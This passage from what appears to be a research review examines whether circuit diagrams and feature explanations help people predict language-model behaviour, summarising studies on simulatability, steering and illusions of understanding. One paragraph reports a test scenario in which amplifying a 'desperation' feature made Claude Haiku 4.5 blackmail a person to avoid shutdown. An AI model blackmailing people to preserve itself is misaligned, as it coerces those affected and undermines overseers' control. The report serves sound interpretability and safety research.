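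### Two features for "green"

Knowing what a feature connects to should help with the problem that Arad and colleagues identified. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) tested this on features that look alike but have different effects. Their work appeared in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of early results from Anthropic's interpretability team.

The main example is the question "What is the color of grass?", which the model answers with "Green". Two of the active features, A and B, respond to the word "green" in similar contexts, mostly computer code. They also promote words related to green and are in similar layers. But suppressing feature A leaves the answer unchanged, while suppressing feature B changes it to "Red".

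The researchers then listed the later features that A and B each connect to most strongly. They ranked the connections by TWERA, a measure that combines the weight between two features with statistics on how they activate together. Feature A connects mainly to features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that represent colours in web pages. Feature B connects to features for naming colours in various languages, including one for saying "green".

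If feature A concerns hex codes, it should affect the answer to a question about them. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This is a good example of an explanation leading to a new prediction, although the people who made the prediction had also developed the method.

For a broader test, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five features. The features in a group looked similar, but suppressing only one of them would change the answer to a given prompt. Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's language models, ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. It repeated the task with the features in different orders, so that the right one appeared in every position twice. The score was the normalised rank of the right feature:

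normalised rank = (rank given to the right feature − 1) ÷ (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random rankings average 0.5. The result depended on what Opus 4.7 saw about each feature:

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
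| All three | 0.355 |

Opus 4.7 did little better than chance when it saw only the activating texts, which are the evidence researchers usually use to write labels. Adding the words that a feature promotes barely helped, while the feature's connections helped more. Even the best score, 0.355, is modest. In a group of five, it corresponds to an average rank of 2.4 for the right feature, compared with 3 for a random order.

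The near-failure with activating texts is partly due to the researchers' choice of features that such texts don't easily distinguish. Labels may work better on features that look different from one another. The test is also very small, with only ten cases. Repeating the rankings in different orders removes the influence of position but doesn't add cases. If the groups count equally, moving the right feature from last place to first in a single group would improve the average by 0.1, which is about the whole difference between the worst and best conditions. Goel and colleagues give no margins of error, and the team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings a colleague presents at a lab meeting.

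The researchers also describe a case in which the choice of feature had more serious consequences. In a test scenario, an AI assistant discovers that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of several features related to desperation had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. Amplifying that feature made the model resort to blackmail, but amplifying the others did not. This is a single case, and the post does not report a prediction recorded beforehand.

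The reader in the ranking test was a language model, so the scores don't show how well people would do. People could take almost the same test, with some seeing only the activating texts and others also seeing the connections. The test would need many more than ten groups of features, including some in which no feature changes the answer, so that participants couldn't assume that exactly one feature in each group does. An attribution graph might help people more than the TWERA lists helped Opus 4.7, because its edges apply to the specific prompt, while the lists show connections typical of many prompts.

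## Predicting from a whole circuit diagram

As of early December 2026, no controlled study seems to have asked people to predict a language model's outputs, or the effects of interventions on it, from an attribution graph, though a small or unpublished one could easily have escaped notice. In one of the nearest tests, people studied a real circuit graph but did not have to predict the model's behaviour. In the others, people made predictions from a complete description of a tiny model.

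### Students with a circuit page

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application for people who are not interpretability specialists. One of its three pages shows a circuit graph for OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, next to a summary written by a second model. Eighteen computer science undergraduates spent about an hour with the application and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices averaged 95 per cent, students with some experience 98 per cent and experts 100 per cent.

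The novices got on average less than half a question wrong out of nine, so more experienced participants had almost no room to score higher. The lack of a significant correlation between experience and score (p = 0.23) is therefore weak evidence that the application closed the gap between novices and experts. Eidt and Feldhus describe no group that answered without the explanations, and they present the scores as a measure of how well participants understood the pages, not how well they could predict what OLMo-2 would do. The main circuit graph often overwhelmed the students, who also relied on the person running the session for context.

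The application checks its own summaries, and 96 to 98 per cent of their claims about circuits passed. This check mostly compares the summary with the graph, so it can't detect a graph that misdescribes OLMo-2. One claim, that early layers deal with the basic elements of the text, passed because the checking model classified it as a well-established general principle. A student could learn this claim without learning anything new about OLMo-2. Separately, ablating the circuits' features in OLMo-2 changed the output more than ablating random features did, which suggests that the features matter but doesn't test the summaries.

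### Tracing a small model by hand

If a model is small enough, the explanation can be the model itself. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people on the recruitment site Prolific everything they needed to calculate a model's yes-or-no answer. Each person worked through a decision tree (a flow chart of comparisons), a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum into an answer) and a neural network with three hidden units. The worksheets for the last two set out every multiplication and addition step by step.

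After calculating an answer, people saw the same input with one number slightly changed and had to give the new answer. They could look at their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The researchers balanced the inputs so that guessing, or always saying that the answer stayed the same, would be right half the time. They analysed responses from the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried.

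| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |

People did no better than chance at predicting the neural network's behaviour on the changed input, even though the worksheet left nothing out and a program following it would have scored 100 per cent. People can therefore fail to predict what a network will do even when they have a complete and perfectly faithful explanation of it.

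Slack and colleagues measured a model's size by counting the operations needed to run it on an input. In their example decision tree, one input required 17 operations and another, which ended deeper in the tree, required 32. Accuracy fell as the count rose for decision trees but showed no clear trend for the other two types of model. People consistently failed on the largest neural networks, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a calculation. The researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only neural networks were that large, so the type of model could also explain the difficulty.

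A person who gets each step of a calculation right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. Recalculating everything downstream of an ablation in an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes would take far more than 100 steps. Readers would presumably follow only the strongest edges. Slack and colleagues' results don't show how well this strategy would work, because their participants had to do the arithmetic.

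### When visible weights get in the way

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants, who saw a linear model's price predictions for apartments in New York. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone in these four groups saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

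In the first experiment, 1,250 participants studied ten apartments, along with the model's predictions and the actual prices. They then guessed what the model would predict for twelve new apartments. After each guess, they saw the model's prediction and estimated the price themselves. The researchers measured simulation error as the distance between a participant's guess and the model's prediction for the ten new apartments with ordinary layouts.

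People who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed its predictions with significantly less error than the other groups, while people who saw all eight weights had the highest error. Based on the published test statistics, the average error was roughly 0.8 standard deviations lower with two visible weights than with a hidden model, and roughly 0.3 higher with eight. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, found the same pattern. Showing the whole model therefore made its predictions harder to guess when there was too much to look at, even though the information was accurate.

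The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. In both experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who could not. Those who saw the weights also made worse price estimates for the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

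Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible weights distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. When they added a note in the fourth experiment pointing out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. People with visible weights had also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, where everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model. These were laypeople using a linear model, and nobody knows whether specialists reading a circuit would behave the same way. But a graph could plausibly help people predict a model's usual answers while making them less alert to its mistakes, so a study has to measure both.

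### Four grandmasters

In chess, researchers have tested whether people can learn from the internals of a much larger network. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for directions that separated its preferred lines of play from weaker ones. They called these directions concepts, tested whether an earlier version of the network could learn them, and discarded the 97.6 per cent that failed. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because these did not seem new enough compared with human play.

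Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four of the surviving concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
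| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because any set of whole-number changes that fits these counts and this average has a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be significant at the 5 per cent level with a standard error of 0.3.

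The grandmaster study lacks a comparison group. Grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions might have improved just as much, because they had learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. They ran this comparison on the machine student, which improved significantly less when it studied random positions. That is good evidence that the example positions contain something specific to learn, but it doesn't establish that the grandmasters learned it.

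The scores also mix understanding of AlphaZero with skill at chess. AlphaZero usually finds the best move, so anyone who becomes better at this type of position will match it more often, whether or not they know how it chooses. A grandmaster who considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it would get the same score as one who never thought of it. The explanations were examples of play with no labels or diagram, so the study supports teaching people a concept by example but provides little evidence about whether they could follow a circuit.

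### Fixes without a diagnosis

Steering lets people act on an explanation, and a successful action can look like proof of understanding. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while the participants repaired mistakes made by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Only one of them had used steering before.

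Participants worked with SemanticLens, a web tool that lists the features contributing most to a prediction, with a label and example images for each. In the first task, words written on a picture overrode the picture's content in the model's prediction. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one. For each task, participants first examined the features without being able to change them, then received a slider for each feature that multiplied its activation by a number between 0 and 2.

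All eight participants corrected both failures. Seven had recognised the problem with written words, and six had found the feature responsible. All eight had recognised the gender bias, and seven had found its feature. One participant corrected the written-words failure on the fourth attempt without identifying the problem or the feature. Two others each corrected one failure without finding the feature responsible.

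Such fixes are possible because the tool ranks the likely causes and shows the result of every change, so a person can keep trying until something works. A fix may also be unrelated to the cause of the error, because boosting the right answer can work regardless of what produced the wrong one. One participant amplified features related to bananas and cities until CLIP answered "Banana" and "Berlin".

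Only one of the eight understood what the slider did. Four thought of it as adjusting weights, and one as fine-tuning, which means training the model further. In a simple graph, doubling a feature's activation has the same effect as doubling its outgoing weights, so the first misconception can go unnoticed. But someone who thinks the slider retrains the model would wrongly expect it to permanently change the model's answers for other images.

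Labarta and colleagues attribute the perfect success rate partly to obvious failures that people could often spot from the image alone, and they warn against expecting similar success on subtler ones. The second task also always followed the first, so participants had already had some practice. Six of the eight stated a hypothesis before using the slider, which comes close to intervention prediction, but the researchers did not score these hypotheses as forecasts. A small change to the procedure would allow scoring if participants wrote down the answer they expect, and roughly how confident CLIP will be in it, before moving the slider.

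Labarta and colleagues know of only two earlier projects that measured what steering does for users. One was a study with 12 users that evaluated the usability and workflow of *ConceptViz*, a visual tool for exploring features of language models. In the other, 190 people rated the emotion and clarity of steered text but did not have to predict the results of steering.

### What even a perfect reader would miss

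People would still make some wrong predictions even if they read every graph correctly, because the graphs leave out part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues' method holds the attention patterns fixed, so a reader can't work out the effect of an edit that makes the model attend to different words. Error nodes and pruning hide other influences.

The graph also omits inactive features. Suppose a feature for "places in Korea" is inactive on the Kyoto prompt only because "places in Japan" suppresses it. Ablating "places in Japan" would activate the Korean feature and might raise the score of "won". The graph has no node for the Korean feature, so even a careful reader would have no reason to expect this.

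A graph also describes only one prompt. The connection weights in the replacement model are the same for every prompt, but the activations and attention patterns vary. A reader who applies the Kyoto graph to a sentence about Osaka is assuming that roughly the same features will be active and interact in the same way. This may well be true, but the graph does not show it.

Graphs can also be wrong about the interventions they do cover. *DifFRACT* tests an image-generating model that tends to draw a cat even when the prompt asks for no cat. According to the graph, amplifying features for emptiness should remove the cat. The cat was absent from 12.5 per cent of images with this intervention and from 8.75 per cent without it, a difference of three images out of 80. Directly suppressing the cat feature removed the cat every time. Someone who read the graph correctly would therefore have made a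 confident but mostly wrong prediction about amplifying the emptiness features.

The GPT-2 circuits that Zhang and colleagues examined in 2026 did not account for most of the model's errors. People who learned one of these circuits perfectly would therefore be worst at predicting the model's behavior on the prompts it gets wrong, where an explanation would be most useful.

Two circuits can pass the same validation and still conflict, as the short and extended versions of the GPT-2 circuit did over the role of the object. Suppose two graphs of the same behaviour each imply the right answer on 80 per cent of two-option items. If they are never wrong on the same item, they will imply different answers on 40 per cent of the test. People given different graphs could then read them equally well and earn the same score, but hold quite different beliefs about the model. Experimenters can check for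 this before recruiting anyone by training two replacement models and finding the items where their graphs imply different answers.

### A design for the missing study

A study of attribution graphs could assign 240 people at random to four groups of 60:

| Group | What people see besides the prompt and the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Real graph | Labelled features, their activations and all edges with their strengths |
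| Labels only | The same labels and activations in an alphabetical list |
| Shuffled graph | The same diagram with labels swapped between similar nodes |
| No graph | Nothing |

Computer science students would be suitable participants, since they resemble the people who might start using such graphs and are easier to recruit than specialists. Everyone would first complete the same tutorial on a practice graph and pass a short quiz, including a question on what "ablate" means. The SemanticLens interviews suggest that many people would otherwise misunderstand the intervention they were asked about. Participants should work without a facilitator, because a facilitator's hints could become part of the explanation.

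The experimenters would draw 24 prompts at random from a longer list before looking at any graphs, and would keep any graphs that turned out to be confusing. They would also need to label and group the features without tailoring the labels or groups to the questions. One way to do this is with Arora and colleagues' *ADAG*, which groups features by their measured effects and uses a language model to describe each group. Each person would study six graphs, so 15 people in every group would see each graph.

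Every graph would come with three questions of the form "After which of these two interventions does the model give its original answer a lower probability?" The comparison of "Texas" with "Dallas" could be rewritten this way. The experimenters would run all the interventions on the original model, discard pairs whose effects differ by less than 10 percentage points, and pick three of the remaining pairs at random. Random selection is fairer than deliberately choosing pairs for which the labels alone are misleading, because that would guarantee an advantage for the graph. The experimenters would report the results for misleading pairs separately.

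For a fourth question, people would predict whether the model will answer a related new prompt correctly. The experimenters would choose these prompts so that the model gets half of them wrong. If people with the real graph do worse on this question than people without one, the graph may be distracting them the way visible weights distracted people from the odd apartment.

The main outcome should be the real-graph group's accuracy on the 18 intervention questions minus the labels-only group's, because this difference measures what the connections add. Comparing the real-graph group with the no-graph group gives the full explanation gain. The experimenters should also record how long people take and how confident they are in each answer, and score every answer against both the original model and the mechanical reader.

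With 60 people per group, the study could reliably detect a gain of about 8 points if all graphs were equally helpful, but they probably aren't. If the true gain varies between graphs with a standard deviation of 10 points, sampling 24 graphs adds a standard error of 10 ÷ √24, or about 2 points, which raises the smallest gain the study could reliably detect to about 10 points. With only four graphs, it would be about 16 points, however carefully the experimenters chose the questions.

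Before paying any participants, the researchers should run the mechanical reader on all 72 intervention questions. Suppose people score 60 per cent without a graph, and people with one give the answer it implies on 85 per cent of questions, whether that answer is right or wrong. To raise their accuracy to 68 per cent, the graph has to imply the right answer on at least 76 per cent of questions. If the mechanical reader scores much lower than that, the researchers need to improve the graphs before recruiting participants.

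## Comparing felt understanding with correct predictions

People judge their own understanding badly, particularly their understanding of mechanisms. Researchers therefore can't rely on asking people whether they understood a circuit explanation, though doing so would make experiments much easier to run.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood things like zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes the procedure:

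1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil named the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for causal mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. A circuit explanation describes a causal mechanism, so it is the kind of knowledge that people overrate most.

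Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four suspected causes of the illusion, two of which fit circuits closely. One is that people who can name a system's main parts assume they know how the whole system works. A reader of the Kyoto graph can name "places in Japan" and "a currency comes next" without being able to say what happens to "yen" when a researcher ablates either one. The other is that nobody knows what a complete explanation would look like, so a tidy five-node graph can easily seem complete.

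The wording of the question can also affect people's ratings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who knows only that the model names the local currency might give a high rating when asked how well they understand "how the model does this". It would be better to ask how well they could say which features led to "yen" and what each contributed.

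A fall in the rating is also hard to interpret. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) describes three studies in which people who tried to explain one thing then reported knowing less about unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zip works, for example, they gave lower ratings for how snow forms. Trying to explain something may therefore make people more modest in general, without showing them a particular gap in their understanding. To find out whether someone overrates their understanding of a graph, an experimenter has to compare the rating with what the person can predict.

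### Rating a loan model five times

Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to explanations of AI. Their participants acted as private lenders on an invented lending website, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven facts about the borrower. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with red cells for facts that had raised the predicted risk and blue cells for facts that had lowered it, according to SHAP. They could also load more requests, or invent one and see the model's prediction for it.

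Forty people took part over video with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. The online group first spent about five minutes looking at the predictions without explanations. Everyone then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model worked, took a test and saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the borrower's characteristics, and a 7 meant they also understood how particular values affected the predictions and interacted with each other.

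| Average rating after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges the predicted risk fell into, and in the other two they picked the request with the highest or lowest risk out of three. Participants with a moderator averaged 2.85 correct answers, and those online averaged 2.66. Both scores are significantly better than the 1.86 expected from guessing, but they are low for people who had just claimed to know at least which characteristics mattered most.

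Writing an explanation significantly lowered the ratings only in the moderated group, whose members spent 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 minutes in the online group. Taking the test did not significantly lower the ratings in either group, but seeing the results lowered them in both, so people evidently can't tell from answering questions that their answers are wrong. After seeing the results, 67 per cent of the online participants reduced their rating by at least a point.

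The study did not test the online group's predictions before showing the explanations, so it could not measure how much the explanations improved them. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.42 rise in the group's ratings when the explanations appeared was justified. The final drop in ratings was not purely a correction, because online participants with five right answers, nearly twice the average, also tended to lower theirs. They may have expected to do even better, or not realised how hard the test was.

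### Confidence and accuracy on one scale

A rating of 4.75 out of 7 can't be subtracted from a score of 2.66 out of 8. Chromik and colleagues also asked how confident people were in each answer, but they used a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident", which has the same problem. An experimenter can avoid it by asking for the probability that the answer is right. With two options, the scale runs from 50 per cent for a pure guess to 100 per cent for certainty. Then:

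overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

If people are 85 per cent confident on average and get 68 per cent of the questions right, they are overconfident by 17 points.

This average doesn't measure whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Two people could both fit the figures above if one reported 85 per cent confidence on every question and the other reported 95 per cent on the questions they got right and about 64 per cent on those they got wrong. Both would be overconfident by 17 points, but a colleague could use the second person's confidence to decide which answers to check. The experimenter should therefore also report mean confidence on right answers minus mean confidence on wrong ones, which is zero for the first person and 31 points for the second.

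Neither measure is very informative about one individual in a short test. With 18 questions and a true accuracy of 68 per cent, a person's score has a standard error of 11 points, so a gap of 17 points could easily be due to chance. The measures are more useful for comparing groups that answer the same questions. Comparisons between groups that answer different questions are less reliable, because an experimenter can make people look overconfident by choosing cases in which the model behaves strangely.

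Suppose people without a graph are right 60 per cent of the time and 65 per cent confident, while people with a graph are right 68 per cent of the time and 85 per cent confident. The graph added 8 points of accuracy and 20 points of confidence. If a shuffled graph adds as much confidence as the real one, the extra confidence probably comes from the diagram's appearance.

People can also be overconfident about the model while judging accurately how well they read the graph. In the earlier example with the mechanical reader, people gave the answer the graph implied on 85 per cent of items but were right on only 71 per cent, mostly because the graph was sometimes wrong. If their confidence was 85 per cent, it matched how often they read the graph correctly but was 14 points higher than their accuracy about the model. A warning about how often the graph is wrong would help them more than practice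 in reading it.

Chromik and colleagues' results suggest collecting the overall rating three times: before the prediction task, after it, and once people have seen their score. The first two ratings show what people believe without feedback, which most readers of a published circuit don't get. The third shows how readily participants change their minds after seeing their score.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

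Real explanations are often somewhat unfaithful, and readers usually can't check them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the correctness of an explanation and measured both prediction and felt understanding. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw a series of curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. A heatmap on each curve marked the parts that supposedly mattered to the AI.

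The researchers drew each curve as a randomly wandering line and added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B, at a random position and covering 15 per cent of the curve's length. The "AI" was not a trained model and followed this rule without error. Since the wandering line had peaks and valleys of its own, people needed the heatmap to know which one determined the class, but the heatmap showed only its location and not which class was right.

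To make explanations less correct, the researchers shifted the highlighted area sideways so that 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it still covered the added peak or valley. Each person saw only one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then made predictions for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

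| Correctness | People | Average accuracy | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100 per cent. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, with an interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. There was no detectable difference in accuracy between 70 and 55 per cent, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. They take these results as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 per cent, but the evidence for one is weak. At 70 per cent correctness, people were already only 4.4 points above guessing, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. A steady decline that stopped at chance would look much the same.

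The averages hide a split between people who worked out how to predict the AI and people who didn't. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others stayed near chance. With explanations that were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15. Poorer explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI at all.

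More than half of the participants with perfect explanations fell short of 16, although the heatmap highlighted the right place every time. Some curves may have been ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, not the curve underneath, when asked for the AI's pattern, so they may not have understood what the colours were for. Readers of attribution graphs could have the same problem if they study the nodes and edges without relating them to the prompt.

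The percentages don't carry over to circuits, because Baer and colleagues defined correctness as overlap with a known region. Ameisen and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.72 between a graph's edges and the measured effects of ablation, but that doesn't make the graph 72 per cent correct in this sense. Every participant in the Baer study saw a heatmap, so the study can't show whether the worst heatmaps misled people or just failed to help.

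### Good predictions from the wrong rule

Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 of 20 curves correctly with perfect explanations, only 12 named the right rule. Nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Luck can't account for these 11 people's scores, because the chance of guessing 16 or more correctly is about 0.6 per cent, and 51 guessers would produce fewer than one such score on average.

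So the participants had learned something, and Baer and colleagues see two possibilities. They may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, which is plausible for an abstract curve. Or they may have learned to use the heatmap in a way that gave the right answers without correctly understanding what the AI did. For instance, a person might have chosen Class A whenever the highlighted stretch of curve was high on the screen, which would often agree with the real rule because a peak raises the curve.

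If the second possibility is true of even some of them, a good prediction score shows only that people can predict the kind of case in the test. The solution, as with rival circuits, is to include cases where the likely wrong rules give different answers. For example, a highlighted peak in a stretch where the whole curve is low would identify people who judge by height.

Asking people to state the rule is a useful addition to prediction tests, but it can't replace them. Two coders sorted the answers into right, wrong and none, and initially disagreed on 27 of the 200. Some people also named the rule without predicting well. At 85 per cent correctness, only 8 of the 17 who named it got 16 or more curves right, perhaps because the heatmap sometimes drew their attention to the wrong bump. Before claiming that people understand a circuit, a researcher would want them to predict interventions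 correctly and say which route through the graph led them to each prediction.

### Ratings that follow accuracy only sometimes

Baer and colleagues' participants also rated five statements about the explanations, including one about whether they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct explanations, these ratings correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. At lower levels of correctness, most correlations were close to zero.

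At 70 and 55 per cent correctness, the ratings could hardly have tracked people's scores, because most of the differences between people were luck. If everyone had guessed, scores on 20 two-option questions would have had a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5. At 85 per cent, the standard deviation was 17.9 points, so some people really were better than others, yet most of the ratings did not reflect this. However, with 51 people per group, each correlation has a margin of error of nearly 0.3, so the contrast between 85 and 100 per cent needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

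The ratings themselves were worryingly high. When explanations were 70 per cent correct, 40 per cent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and when explanations were 55 per cent correct, 37 per cent agreed, although average accuracy was barely above guessing. With perfect explanations, 59 per cent agreed. People seem to have noticed only faintly that the heatmap was highlighting the wrong place.

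There is a strong argument for keeping prediction as the main test, even though some people predicted well from the wrong rule. Ratings of felt understanding may roughly show who has understood a faithful graph, but a researcher would first have to know that the graph is faithful. A prediction test doesn't require this, because predictions are checked against what the model does, and someone who trusts a bad graph will get them wrong.

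Hase and Bansal had already found ratings unhelpful in their simulation tests. Participants answered the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. For income records, the composite explanation had the second-highest average rating of the five methods, 5.10, although it had barely improved predictions. But LIME had both the highest rating, 5.36, and the largest improvement, so the ratings weren't consistently misleading.

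The researchers then checked whether individual people did better on the items whose explanations they rated more highly. For film reviews, the interval for the change in accuracy when a rating rose from 4 to 5 was −2.9 to 5.2 percentage points. For income records, it was −2.6 to 5.3. Both intervals include zero, but Hase and Bansal point out that this doesn't show there is no association. The data are also consistent with a true effect of 5 points per rating step, which would be quite useful.

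### More trust, same chatbots

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 ordinary users to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a circular diagram, based on data from inside a language model, of how strongly the chatbot was likely to show traits such as empathy, flattery and toxicity. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

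The researchers had found a direction inside Llama 3.2, a small language model, for each pair of opposite traits. They took the model's average activations on responses that showed a trait and subtracted its average activations on responses that showed the opposite. The diagram displayed how far the user's instructions pushed the model along each direction. It labelled the directions but showed no connections between them, so it resembled a list of features more than a circuit.

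People who saw the diagram rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again 6.05. After the chat, they trusted their chatbot more than those who had not seen it (5.60 compared with 5.13, p = 0.042). Yet both groups wrote about as many versions of their instructions (1.64 with the diagram and 1.58 without) and ended up with chatbots that had similar traits. Those who saw the diagram were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

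Karny and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the diagram increased trust. Before seeing the diagram, the group that saw it already trusted the chatbot slightly, though not significantly, more than the other group, and the change in trust from before to after did not differ between the groups. Their result is also the only significant one among ten comparisons.

The lack of an effect on design is easier to believe, although it doesn't prove that people learned nothing. Most were probably content with their first attempt at a supportive chatbot, and they had only ten minutes to chat and revise. One participant had asked for honesty, saw in the diagram that the chatbot would not prioritize it, and then received false information from the chatbot, so the diagram had given an accurate warning. The study doesn't show how often this happened, because participants predicted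 their chatbot's traits only before they saw the diagram. Having them predict again afterwards, and scoring those predictions against the chatbot's actual replies, would have tested demonstrated understanding.

### Calling a feature interpretable

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders sometimes have people look at a feature's most strongly activating examples and judge whether the feature is interpretable. One example is the comparison of 162 neurons and features that Colin and colleagues mention, all rated by a single author. Such a judgment records whether the rater feels that they understand the feature, even though it sounds like a fact about the feature itself. The rater stops after the second step of Rozenblit and Keil's procedure.

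This kind of rating cannot show that the rater is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first thought the 6-plus-9 feature represented "any sum ending in 5". That description would have received an excellent score because it fit the feature's examples perfectly.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), an essay in the philosophy of science, argues that scientists may well overestimate their understanding just as other people do, so expertise doesn't obviously protect against this error. Interpretability researchers have seen many features and quickly spot themes, which could make them better at recognising real patterns, more willing to accept false ones, or both. Agreement from a second rater doesn't show that a description is correct, because both raters may find the same wrong description attractive.

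Researchers can easily check interpretability ratings against predictions. After each rating, they can show the rater two new excerpts, ask which one activates the feature, and record the rater's confidence. If features rated as interpretable are much easier to predict than the rest, the ratings are somewhat credible for that set of features. Paulo and Belrose's task of finding the odd text out doesn't use ratings at all.

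### The case for asking people anyway

A rating takes a few seconds and requires no correct answer, so a researcher can collect ratings for thousands of features or for a graph whose interventions nobody has run. Baer and colleagues, by contrast, needed about 50 people per group and 40 curves per person to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points.

People can also report problems that a prediction score does not show. Even with perfect heatmaps, fewer than 35 per cent of Baer and colleagues' participants agreed that the explanations seemed complete. The students who used Eidt and Feldhus's application got nearly every question right, but many found the circuit graph overwhelming, and people tend not to use tools that overwhelm them. Users are the right people to ask whether a graph is readable and whether they would open it again, because both questions are about their own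 experience.

It is sensible to use ratings while designing a graph and predictions to judge whether it works. A designer could show ten people three layouts, drop the one that everybody finds confusing, and run the more demanding prediction test only on the other two. But the most pleasing layout may leave out the complications that readers need, so the designer shouldn't discard a layout merely because it makes people feel less sure.

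Measuring both felt understanding and correct predictions can also benefit the participants. At the end of Chromik and colleagues' study, 85 per cent of the moderated group and 69 per cent of the online group agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding of the AI.

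## Using language models in place of human participants

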